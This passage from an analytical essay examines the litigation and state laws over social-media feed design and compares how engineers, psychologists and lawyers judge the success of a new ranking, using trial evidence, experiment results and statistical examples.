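If the smaller effect were the only evidence, all 130 depressed teenagers would lose in court. Infinite scroll would have made 30 of them ill, but each has only a 23% chance of being one of those 30. With the larger effect, all 250 would win, including 100 who would have become depressed anyway. The chance that the feature caused a given teenager's depression exceeds 50% only if the feature more than doubles the risk.

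The calculation assumes that infinite scroll never prevents depression and never makes an existing case worse. Juries also hear evidence about the individual, such as when her symptoms began and what else was happening in her life, which can put the chance in her case well above or below the average. In California, the design must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a trivial factor but not necessarily the only one. A plaintiff can therefore win even though experiments have found small average effects, so her victory wouldn't show that the average effect is large.

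### The K.G.M. trial

The first of these cases to reach a jury opened in Los Angeles in January 2026. The plaintiff, known as K.G.M., was a 20-year-old Californian who said she had become hooked on YouTube and Instagram at primary school. She accused the companies of negligence and failing to warn of the dangers. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations for her compulsive use. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

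In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies' request to decide the case without a jury and described some of the evidence on causation. An expert witness, Bagot, had concluded that certain design features could cause the kind of mental harm K.G.M. described. K.G.M. testified that autoplay had contributed to her addiction, and social media to her anxiety and depression. Google argued that this wasn't enough and called the causation issues "undeniably complex". Kuhl agreed that they were complex and left them to the jury.

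Kuhl was deciding only whether jurors had a genuine dispute to resolve, so her ruling doesn't mean she found the expert's conclusions correct. K.G.M. could describe how she used the apps and how she felt, but she couldn't observe how she would have felt without them. Kuhl also treated evidence about features TikTok shares with other platforms as relevant to the claim against TikTok. A researcher would want to check whether a shared feature such as infinite scroll has the same effect on each platform.

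The failure-to-warn claim depends on a different counterfactual, which is what the family would have done if the companies had warned them. K.G.M.'s mother learned of the dangers from a television programme long after her daughter had started using the apps. She testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known. That is plausible, but people can't easily know years later how they would have reacted to a warning.

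On 25 March, after more than a week of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million. On the court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jurors answered yes to whether the company had been negligent in the service's "design or operation" and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. Neither question names a feature, so an engineer can't tell from the answers whether to remove autoplay or change the ranking.

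In June, Kuhl refused to order a new trial. According to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". The verdict is not yet final. Google said it would appeal, and Meta appealed in July, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

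### Can a court separate design from content?

Kuhl's distinction between design and content matters because federal law protects platforms from many claims about what their users post. She repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content. In practice, the two may cause harm together. Suppose an experiment varied both and found these rates of depression:

| | Feed that stops after 20 videos | Infinite scroll |
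|---|---|---|
| Cookery videos | 10% | 10% |
| Body-image videos | 12% | 20% |

Infinite scroll does no harm in the cookery feed but adds 8 percentage points in the body-image feed. The harm therefore depends on the content, but also on infinite scroll, since most of it disappears when the feed stops. In her pretrial ruling, Kuhl wrote that a company could be liable for infinite scroll even if the feature did its damage by keeping someone watching harmful content.

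A feed's design could also harm people regardless of what they watch, for example by keeping them awake. An experiment that recorded both sleep and mood could help distinguish that effect from the effect of the videos.

No other jury has yet decided one of the Los Angeles cases. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) reports that one plaintiff settled with three companies and then dropped the claims against Meta. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that the next trial, involving two young women, ended during jury selection when Snap settled, as the other companies already had. Thousands of similar cases are pending. One verdict is poor evidence of how often such claims are justified, because lawyers and judges chose the case as a test and the parties settled others.

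Settlements can change feeds without any finding on whether they caused harm. In August, Meta settled with nearly all the states for up to $18 billion and agreed to a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18. It will also let teenagers choose a non-algorithmic feed, which parents can make the default, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*.

### New Mexico's claims about a whole population

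New Mexico sued Meta on behalf of the public, so it didn't have to prove that a feed had made a particular child ill. It argued that Meta knew its platforms exposed children to sexual exploitation and mental harm but presented the platforms as safer than they were. On 24 March 2026, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law. The award was $375 million, based on the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to the ConsumerAffairs article *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*.

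Many of the same experts testified in both trials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million* (2026). But the New Mexico jury reached its verdict in only seven hours. That verdict is weaker evidence about ranking, because a company can mislead parents about safety regardless of how its feed affects the average child. Meta said it would appeal.

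The state then asked a judge, sitting without a jury, to declare Meta's platforms a public nuisance. States have traditionally used this kind of claim against conduct such as polluting rivers. Population studies address it more directly than K.G.M.'s claim because it concerns harm to the community. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico for teen mental health* reports that he also imposed monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications for five years. Meta plans to appeal this ruling too.

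The judge in New Mexico's case against Meta did not order the company to change its ranking. He repeatedly cited free speech and Section 230, the federal law on user content, as reasons he could not make Meta change its algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Yet the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), cites the same decision as holding that Section 230 doesn't protect algorithms and engagement features. Both accounts could be right if the judge thought that Meta had to pay for the harm these features caused, but that a court could not dictate how it selects and displays posts.

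In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after another jury verdict against it. That case concerned privacy and content moderation on Facebook, not the design of feeds, according to the Associated Press report *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

### Whose conduct is a recommendation?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posts. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Meta. It is less clear whether Section 230 protects Meta when Facebook recommends the post to a million people who never looked for it.

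Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms from lawsuits over their recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't bar the claim. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit dismissed her case because it regarded arranging and ranking other people's posts as part of publishing them.

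One argument for the Fourth Circuit's view is that every service must put posts in some order, so little of the protection would remain if ordering posts removed it. The Third Circuit's view better reflects how feeds work, since the author of a blackout video doesn't decide that a ten-year-old will see it. Kuhl avoided choosing between them by basing liability on features such as infinite scroll, which affect how people use the app whatever it shows them.

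A company may still face a trial even where Section 230 applies. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, described Section 230 as a defence to liability rather than immunity from a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

### Is a ranking speech?

The First Amendment protects editors' choices as well as writers' words. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. But it left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

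Judge Edward Davila relied on that gap in August 2026, when he refused to suspend a California law on children's feeds. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wrote that a platform makes a moral judgement when it bans posts about self-harm, but only predicts what a user will watch when it recommends cat videos. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests.

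A feed reflects its users imperfectly. X's code lowers the scores of posts that users are likely to report and of repeated posts by one author, and Twitter's ranking showed people political posts they said they didn't want. But these distortions don't necessarily express the company's opinion. If a company chose a ranking only because it increased viewing time, it would be hard to identify what message the company meant to convey.

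Davila's reasoning may give more protection to feeds that pursue social values than to feeds that maximise viewing time, because only a company pursuing such values can name a view that its ranking expresses. For example, it might promote constructive arguments because it thinks they improve public debate. A state might therefore find it easier to restrict a feed that ranks by engagement than one designed to favour a political party.

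Crowell & Moring describe a trade-off between the two protections. If a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment should protect it but Section 230 should not. If it merely passes on what users say, the reverse should hold. Kuhl's reasoning adds another possibility:

| How a court sees the feature | First Amendment protection | Section 230 protection |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own expression | Yes | No |
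| A channel for users' posts | No | Yes |
| A product design that causes harm itself | No | No |

The companies claim both protections. The two claims can be consistent, because Congress can shield editors from lawsuits over choices that the Constitution also protects from government control. But the companies must explain why choosing a post is their own speech when a state regulates it, yet someone else's speech when they are sued over harm to a child.

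### State laws on children's feeds

Three laws in California and New York restrict personalised feeds directly:

| Law | Age group | Main restrictions | Can a parent consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 976 | Under 18 | Personalised feeds, notifications at certain times | Yes |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Under 18 | Personalised feeds, overnight notifications | Yes |
| California's AB 1709 | Under 16 | Personalised feeds, autoplay | No |

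New York passed its law in 2024. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the detailed rules, which she proposed in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, called the law unconstitutional.

NetChoice also challenged SB 976, but in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit allowed most of it to take effect while the case continued. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, as Batt and Dinçer (2025) describe in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*. Davila's ruling came in those cases. The companies have appealed, and the Ninth Circuit will probably hear arguments in spring 2027. SB 976 also limits a minor's feed to one hour a day by default, and from 2027 platforms must assess whether a user is a minor.

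California passed AB 1709 in September 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Platforms must remove the banned features for users under 16 or delete those users' accounts, and could pay up to $50,000 for each child affected, according to Silberling's *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law*.

Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate suits against AB 1709 on 4 November, arguing that it violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230. Meta says the state can't override its editorial judgement about how to display posts. Google says personalised recommendations help young people find suitable videos. TikTok gives the example of a mother who has linked her account to her 15-year-old's and limited use to 30 minutes a day. She has decided that a personalised feed of musicians and science teachers is good for her daughter. TikTok objects that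 AB 1709 leaves this mother no choice, although SB 976 would let her consent (Los Angeles Times, *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children*, 2026).

In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mackey (2026) argues against SB 976 on the grounds that teenagers have free-speech rights too. Recommendations bring young people posts by strangers they would not have known to look for, so restricting feeds affects what they can read as well as what companies can display.

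On 3 December, California's lawyers told a federal judge that the state wouldn't voluntarily delay AB 1709 and that the companies had waited too long to sue (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*).

### How much harm must a state prove?

To enforce these laws, a state only has to show that a platform gave a child a prohibited feature. It doesn't have to show that the feature harmed the child, because the legislature has already decided that the feature is too risky. Evidence of harm matters when a company challenges the law itself.

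How strong the state's evidence must be depends largely on whether judges treat ranking as speech. If they don't, the state usually needs only a rational basis for thinking the law will help. If ranking is speech but the law restricts it for reasons unrelated to its content, the state must show that the harm is real and that the law doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. If the law targets speech because of its content, the state needs a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive method that works.

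In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied the strictest standard and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state had cited psychological studies, but the Court objected that they showed correlation rather than causation, and that any effects were small and hard to distinguish from those of other media. Companies could make similar objections to much of the research on social media. The deactivation experiments assigned people at random, but they studied only adults.

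In its October brief to the Ninth Circuit, California called personalised feeds addictive and said they cause "an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). The state may not have to prove these claims to a scientist's standard if Davila is right that such feeds aren't speech, but the same studies may no longer be enough if the appeals court disagrees with him.

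Lawmakers could instead prohibit harmful outcomes and let companies decide how to prevent them, but such rules are much less clear than a ban on autoplay, and courts have found them too vague. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of another California law, which restricted uses of children's data that were "materially detrimental" to them. Johnson (2026) explains in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the judges thought companies couldn't tell whether the phrase covered lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings.

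A clear rule can still miss its purpose. AB 1709 defines an addictive feed by whether it uses information about the user or their device to choose posts, not by whether anyone uses it compulsively. A feed that predicted which videos a 15-year-old would later be glad to have watched would therefore seem to be illegal, while a list of the most compulsively watched videos in the country, the same for everyone, would not count as an addictive feed.

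If AB 1709 takes effect, its age limit could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could compare teenagers a month short of their sixteenth birthday with otherwise very similar teenagers a month past it. Suppose 40% of the older group get a personalised feed with a parent's consent, none of the younger group do, and the older group sleep 6 minutes less a night on average. If the feed explained the whole gap, those who got it would lose about 15 minutes of sleep a night (6 ÷ 0.4). But the ban on autoplay also ends at 16, and Californians can first get a driving licence at that age, so researchers would have to separate the effect of the feed from the effects of both.

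## Where do the disciplines disagree about what counts as success?

An engineer, a psychologist and a lawyer can accept all the results of a feed experiment and still disagree about whether the new ranking worked. The results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, support each of their views. The table shows assessments of all five rankings together and, separately, of the one that added news from reliable outlets.

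| Yardstick | All five rankings | Added news only | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (minutes a day) | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Facebook −0.38, Reddit −0.04, X +0.19 | Fails on Facebook, may pass on X |
| Users' reported experience | −0.038 SD | −0.068 SD | Fails |
| Well-being | −0.003 SD | −0.016 SD | No detectable effect |
| Affective polarization | −0.027 SD | −0.044 SD | Passes |
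| Legal duty to reduce systemic risks | Not tested | Not tested | No required score |

The time figures for all five rankings may cover only the two that promote constructive posts, but the news ranking shows a similar pattern. It also had the largest estimated fall in polarization and the largest decline in users' reported experience. It would therefore be the first choice of a team that cared only about polarization and the last choice of one that cared only about users' experience.

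The trial ran in the United States, where the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't apply. In the EU, a platform could present such a ranking as a measure against risks to elections, but the Act doesn't specify how far polarization should fall. The news ranking picked articles similar to posts each user had already seen, so a very large platform that adopted it would still have to offer an option without profiling.

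### Which outcome should count?

Engagement is a more defensible measure of success than its critics often allow. Stray, who led the Challenge, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it, and that people spend more time on things that matter to them. On this view, the 7% fall in Facebook use counts against the new rankings. But the verdict also depends on which platforms are included. The title of the team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, fits Facebook less well than it fits the three platforms combined, where reported use fell by a statistically insignificant 0.19 minutes a day.

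Psychologists prefer to ask people how they are, because a habit can outlast the enjoyment that started it. But the answer here depended on the question, since participants reported worse experiences on the platforms and no detectable change in their general well-being. That is plausible, because a feed is a small part of most people's lives. Whether this result counts as failure depends on whether a company owes its users a good product or only a harmless one.

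Political scientists have a reason to look beyond the user, because other people receive much of the benefit of a less hostile feed. Measures of behaviour can also miss such effects. William Brady, who led the Bluesky experiment, told Northwestern University (2026) that over two months engagement ranking had changed the information around people more reliably than it changed what they did. A company that tracked only posts, likes and shares would therefore have seen almost no effect. Brady thinks the change still matters, because people form their view of their opponents from that information.

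Part of the dispute comes from the word "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish several ideals that researchers pursue under that name. Two of these are task reliability, meaning that a system does what its developers or users want, and social judiciousness, meaning that it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society. A recommender that maximises clicks as instructed meets the first ideal but may fail the second. Jha and colleagues advise researchers to keep the ideal separate from the proxies they use to measure it.

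That advice applies to polarization as much as to clicks. The Challenge's index combines warmth toward each party with comfort about having friends from each. Many people care about these feelings because they fear political violence or the decay of democracy. But Stray and colleagues acknowledge that other scholars have found little evidence linking the feelings to either, and their own trial found no detectable change in support for violence. The result can therefore count as a success if the goal is warmer relations between neighbours, but much less so if the goal is to prevent violence.

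A ranking that lowers both polarization and experience seems worthwhile only to someone who puts enough weight on polarization relative to experience. The break-even weight is the fall in experience divided by the fall in polarization.

| Ranking | Fall in polarization (SD) | Fall in experience (SD) | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add news | 0.044 | 0.068 | 1.5 |
| All five together | 0.027 | 0.038 | 1.4 |
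| Promote constructive posts and demote toxic ones | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.4 |

People who care about polarization and experience equally would reject the news ranking and accept the one that demotes toxic posts, and so would people who care only half as much about polarization. They can therefore agree on a ranking without agreeing on the weights. But the estimates are imprecise, and a standard deviation of hostility isn't the same quantity as a standard deviation of bad experiences, so the weights can make a judgement explicit but can't replace it.

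### When a few people lose badly

Suppose a new ranking lowers the well-being of 2% of users by 0.5 SD and raises everyone else's by 0.01 SD. The mean change is:

0.02 × (−0.5) + 0.98 × 0.01 = −0.0002 SD

Utilitarians, who add up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, would consider the ranking's total gains and losses almost equal. Among a million users, 20,000 people lose a total of 10,000 units and 980,000 gain a total of 9,800. If the majority gained 0.011 SD each instead of 0.01, utilitarians would consider the ranking an improvement.

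This way of counting treats everyone's welfare as equally important. It also allows changes that leave some people worse off. Any new ranking for hundreds of millions of people will do that, so a rule against making any group worse off would block almost every change, including a return to the old ranking.

The opposing view considers the effect on each person separately. A loss of 0.5 SD moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 31st percentile, while nobody would notice a gain of 0.01 SD. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thought they should interrupt it however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what the technician suffers.

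A platform often has an option the technician's rescuers lack. For example, if the harm comes from repetition, a cap on similar videos might prevent most of it while taking little away from the majority. But engineers will look for such an option only if they know that the harm falls on a few people, which they can't see from the average. In its November finding on TikTok, the European Commission looked for concentrated harm and stressed the effects on minors and vulnerable adults.

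Concentrated harm also requires a different experiment. For a simple trial with two equal groups, researchers can estimate the size they need with this formula:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the true effect in standard deviations. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the threshold for significance and 0.84 gives the 80% chance.

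| What the trial measures | Effect (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| An effect the size of the Challenge's fall in polarization | 0.027 | 21,500 |
| All users in the example | 0.0002 | 390 million |
| Only the 98% who gain | 0.01 | 157,000 |
| A screened group in which one person in three is vulnerable | 0.16 | 610 |
| Only the vulnerable 2% | 0.5 | 63 |

(The Challenge managed with fewer people than the first row requires because it compared participants' answers with their own earlier ones, which removes lasting differences between them.)

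Only the largest platforms have enough users for the trial in the second row, and far fewer of those users would answer a survey. Even if the trial succeeded, it would show only a trivial average loss. The trial in the last row needs 126 people in total, if researchers can identify vulnerable people beforehand. Real screening makes mistakes, but about 1,200 participants are enough even when two-thirds of the people selected aren't vulnerable.

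Researchers have to name the groups in advance, because a search through many groups afterwards will probably turn up a chance result.

The Challenge's data may contain effects that cancel out. News knowledge showed no detectable change overall, but it fell by 0.147 SD among participants who weren't Democrats and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.047 SD among Democrats. Stray and colleagues tested 24 such differences, by party, race and sex, so about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. This one remains significant after a strict correction for 24 tests. It still needs replicating, because each survey measured knowledge with only five headlines and the result may depend on which stories the researchers picked.

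### Compared with what?

An effect is a difference between two situations, so the choice of comparison can decide the verdict. Suppose people's average well-being under a new ranking is 61 on a 100-point scale:

| Compared with | Average well-being there | Effect of the new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The previous ranking | 58 | +3 |
| A chronological feed | 60 | +1 |
| No app at all | 62 | −1 |

The company's claim that its new feed makes users better off can be true even if its critics are right that the app makes them worse off.

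Engineers usually compare a new ranking with the current one, because they have to decide whether to replace it. This comparison also isolates the effect of the change. But if each ranking becomes the standard for the next, small harms can accumulate unnoticed. Ten changes that each lower well-being by 0.01 SD together lower it by 0.1 SD. Detecting any one of them would take 157,000 people per group. Detecting the total would take only about 1,600 per group, but the platform would have to keep some users on the original ranking.

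A chronological feed appeals to lawmakers because nobody at the company decides which posts deserve attention, but it still favours some accounts over others. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out that it rewards behaviour resembling spam. If someone follows 50 friends who each post once a day and two shops that each post 25 times a day, the shops fill half the feed. The experiment on X also suggests that an earlier ranking can influence whom people follow, and so what their chronological feed contains.

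Comparing use of a feed with not using the app at all suits public health, because it can reveal harm that every version of the feed causes. A parent or a legislature might also face that choice. However, people who left Facebook and Instagram in the deactivation experiments spent much of the time they saved on other apps, so the experiments partly compared one app with another. The effect of one student leaving TikTok can also differ from the effect of a whole campus leaving.

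Which of these comparisons is right depends on who is deciding and what they can change, so none is neutral. A platform that publishes an effect ought to state alongside it which comparison it used.

### Who has to prove it?

Scientists normally assume that a ranking has no effect until evidence shows otherwise. If regulators do the same, they protect people from needless restrictions. Removing a feature can take away something users enjoy, and blaming the wrong feature can distract from the real cause of a problem. Requiring evidence also restrains governments, since an official who is allowed to act on suspicion can act against a feed because of what people read there.

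But failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that there isn't one. Suppose researchers decide in advance that average effects smaller than 0.05 SD in either direction don't matter. A null result then clears a ranking only if the whole confidence interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Here are four outcomes on which the Challenge found no statistically significant effect:

| Outcome | Estimate (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Rules out an effect of 0.05 SD? |
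|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 | Yes |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to 0.055 | No |
| Empathy with opponents | +0.012 | −0.043 to 0.067 | No |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to 0.066 | No |

Only the first result is reassuring by this standard, and only about the average, so a few people could still have a large loss. The 0.05 limit is a value judgement, which is a reason to set it before anyone sees the results.

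Null results also become outdated. The political scientist Kevin Munger trusted the integrity and methods of the researchers who worked with Meta in 2020, but objected to how they framed the results. One of his objections was that 32 months had passed by the time the first papers appeared. A feed can change a great deal in that time, so a result that was correct for Facebook in 2020 may not hold today.

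One argument for letting regulators act first is that platforms control the data and the experiments, and a platform that benefits from uncertainty has little reason to resolve it. Waiting also exposes children to a risk of harm that may be hard to reverse. According to Martin, the European Commission said that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems in its feed, but that the company hadn't analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards. The Commission therefore isn't relying on suspicion alone, although identifying a risk isn't the same as measuring a harm.

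A regulator can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientist would accept, if the measure costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. The rule is to act when:

chance that the harm is real > cost of the measure ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose that repetition, if harmful, lowers users' well-being by 10 units, and that either of two measures would prevent this loss entirely. A cap on similar videos lowers their enjoyment by 1 unit, so it is worthwhile if the chance that repetition is harmful exceeds 10%. A ban on personalised feeds lowers it by 6 units, so the chance must exceed 60%. If the evidence suggests a 30% chance, a regulator should impose the cap but not the ban. Scientists could still call the harm unproven without contradicting that decision.

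In *Better Feeds*, Moehring and colleagues want platforms to give minors a feed that serves their long-term value by default. A platform that doesn't know enough about what that is would have to give them a feed without personalisation. This puts the burden of proof on the platform and gives it a strong incentive to find out. But the fallback is untested too, and for some teenagers a list of whatever is popular nationally could be worse than recommendations based on their interest in music.

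Acting first can also generate evidence. In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, says that differences in regulation will almost inevitably lead platforms to have different versions in each country. Researchers could compare what happens to users of each version, but countries also differ in schools, politics and much else. Researchers would learn more if a regulator introduced a rule in randomly chosen regions first.

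### Can a sound process be enough?

Lawyers often judge conduct instead of results. A surgeon who follows good practice isn't negligent just because the patient dies. Similarly, an election can make a country more polarized whatever online platforms do. Duties about process also suit services as different as a music app and a video feed, and they can cover risks that lawmakers didn't foresee, which a fixed target for results can't.

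The first audits under the Digital Services Act show how little such a process can establish. Big accounting firms wrote most of the reports, which appeared at the end of 2024. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to meaningfully assess systemic risks, especially those involving recommender systems. Some reports disclosed the compliance benchmarks, which the platforms had defined themselves. Chapman's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025) compares the situation to financial auditing without standard definitions, where the result depends on which firm does it.

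Auditors disagreed even about a much simpler duty, the rule on disclosing influencer advertising. According to DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, every platform passed, but the auditors seemed to interpret the rule differently and applied different levels of rigour. A platform that passed with one firm might therefore have failed with another.

In a more troubling example, X's auditor recommended changes, but X hired a new auditor, BDO, instead of working toward them, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). A company can have good reasons to change auditors, but X could complete every step of the process without showing that its feed had become safer.

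Evidence about results is missing. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* criticises the first reports for being vague about the data and methods behind their claims that safeguards work. The EU's first overview of systemic risks also lacks this evidence. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* says later editions are due to cover more of the platforms' best practices as data on the effectiveness of safeguards becomes available. CERRE's *Evaluating Systemic Risk Management Under the DSA* repeats a call from a think tank's 2023 report to establish what "good" looks like and set a benchmark for each area of risk.

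Following a process is a proxy for a good outcome, much as a click is a proxy for value, and we can judge both by the same standard. Hospitals can count hand-washing as a success because evidence links it to fewer infections, but nobody has shown that writing a risk assessment improves teenagers' sleep. Following a process is good evidence of success when earlier research has linked its steps to the outcome, or when one of the steps is to measure the outcome against a comparison group.

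### How a measure wears out

Benchmarks are also subject to Goodhart's law, and a measure can become less reliable even before anybody tries to cheat. Suppose a platform scores each post by a survey-based prediction of how much users value it:

score = true value + error

If value and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally from post to post, then on average only half of a post's lead in the score reflects higher value, so a post that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better than a typical post. By showing the highest-scoring posts, the platform selects for errors that raise the score as well as for value.

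Creators then learn what raises the score. They might thank viewers warmly at the end of each video, which makes people more likely to call it worthwhile. If this makes the variance of the error three times that of the value, only a quarter of a post's lead is real, so the same 4-point lead represents an improvement of 1 point. The platform's average score may rise throughout, so its managers see progress even though the score has become a less accurate measure of value.

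A product team that earns bonuses for reducing the number of reported posts could do so by removing harmful posts or by making the report button harder to find. *Better Feeds* therefore recommends that platforms disclose both the weights in their ranking and the measures they use to judge their product teams.

Regulators' measures can also stop tracking what they were meant to measure. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the European Commission treats how often people open TikTok as an indicator of compulsive use. Suppose someone opens the app 20 times a day for 3 minutes each time. If the company sent fewer notifications but made each session harder to leave, the same person might open it 6 times for 10 minutes each. The indicator would fall by 70%, but the person would still spend an hour a day on the app.

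A regulator can make its tests harder to game by keeping some of them secret or changing them from year to year. But the public can't check a secret test, and companies can't plan for a standard that keeps changing. It may be better to judge a ranking by an outcome the ranking system has no data on, such as sleep reported in an independent survey. The company could still influence the answers, but it would have fewer easy ways to do so.

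### Keeping some users on last year's feed

*Better Feeds* contains the most developed proposal for a measure of success that different disciplines could share. The Knight-Georgetown Institute brought together 16 experts from universities, civil society and industry to write it. Three of them, including Stray, also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The group collectively supports the guidance, though not every member agrees with every part.

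Its central idea is a long-term holdout experiment, which would work like this:

1. Each year, the platform freezes its design for a random group of users, while everyone else gets the year's changes.
2. It keeps the group on the old design for at least 12 months.
3. It compares how many people in each group still use the service after one, six and twelve months.
4. It surveys both groups about their satisfaction and their good and bad experiences, and measures wider outcomes such as well-being and conflict.
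5. It publishes the combined results, which an independent auditor checks.

Many platforms already keep holdout groups, but they publish few of the results. Meta has shared findings from users who saw no adverts for years, and Twitter from users it kept off the personalised feed. Publishing results would change a company's incentives, because everyone could see if a year's changes had raised viewing time but left people less satisfied. The company wouldn't have to reveal what it had changed.

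A yearly holdout would help with several of the disagreements. It would reveal small harms that accumulate over many launches. It would also show results for different outcomes side by side, so an economist could look at retention and a psychologist at well-being. Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to include extra people from groups at higher risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% or 0.1% of users, which would make harm concentrated in those groups easier to detect.

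The year-long experiment can't show whether a feed is good. If a ranking did as much harm in December as in January, the two groups would be equally badly off and the experiment would find no effect. It also tests dozens or hundreds of changes together, so a platform that found a problem would need further tests to learn the cause. And a year may be too short to catch a slow reversal like the one in Facebook's two-year test without quality signals.

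The proposal to disclose weights has a neat answer to one form of gaming. A company could make viewing time look unimportant by measuring it in seconds instead of minutes, which divides its weight by 60 without changing the ranking. *Better Feeds* would therefore multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal:

| Unit | Raw weight | SD of predicted viewing time | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|
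| Minutes | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Seconds | 0.005 | 120 | 0.6 |

To protect trade secrets, platforms would publish only which quartile each signal's weight falls into, along with the overall distribution of weights. A company could still hide a large weight on viewing time by splitting it into five smaller ones, for watching 3, 5, 10, 30 and 60 seconds. Each might fall below the top quartile, even though together they could dominate the ranking.

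### Cost, privacy and gaming

Moehring and colleagues accept that long experiments are expensive and commercially risky. A change that satisfies people over a year may reduce daily use in the first weeks, and managers have to keep it running anyway. The platform must also maintain an old version of its software for some users, who miss a year of improvements.

The burden would vary greatly with a platform's size. *Better Feeds* suggests that if a measure usually moves by a few percentage points a year, the holdout should be able to detect a one-point change. For a yes-or-no question to which about half of users would say yes, this takes roughly 39,000 answers per group. If one person in ten replies to the survey, the platform needs a holdout of 390,000 people. That is 0.4% of a service with 100 million users but almost 20% of one with 2 million. A regulator could reasonably limit the duty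 to the largest platforms or let smaller ones aim for less precision.

Publishing averages for large groups poses little risk to individual privacy. Finding the people most vulnerable to harm is harder, because a platform can't identify users with eating disorders without prying. Outside researchers could recruit volunteers with a diagnosis and keep their names from the company, though these volunteers may differ from people who would never take part in a study.

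Consent is also a problem, because most people in holdout groups never learn that they are in one. To avoid withholding protection, *Better Feeds* would also give holdout groups any change meant only to prevent immediate harm, such as one that reduces suicidal thoughts, as long as it doesn't increase engagement or revenue. This is humane, but the holdout then can't show whether those changes work. They would need separate tests, since they are the changes regulators have most reason to ask about.

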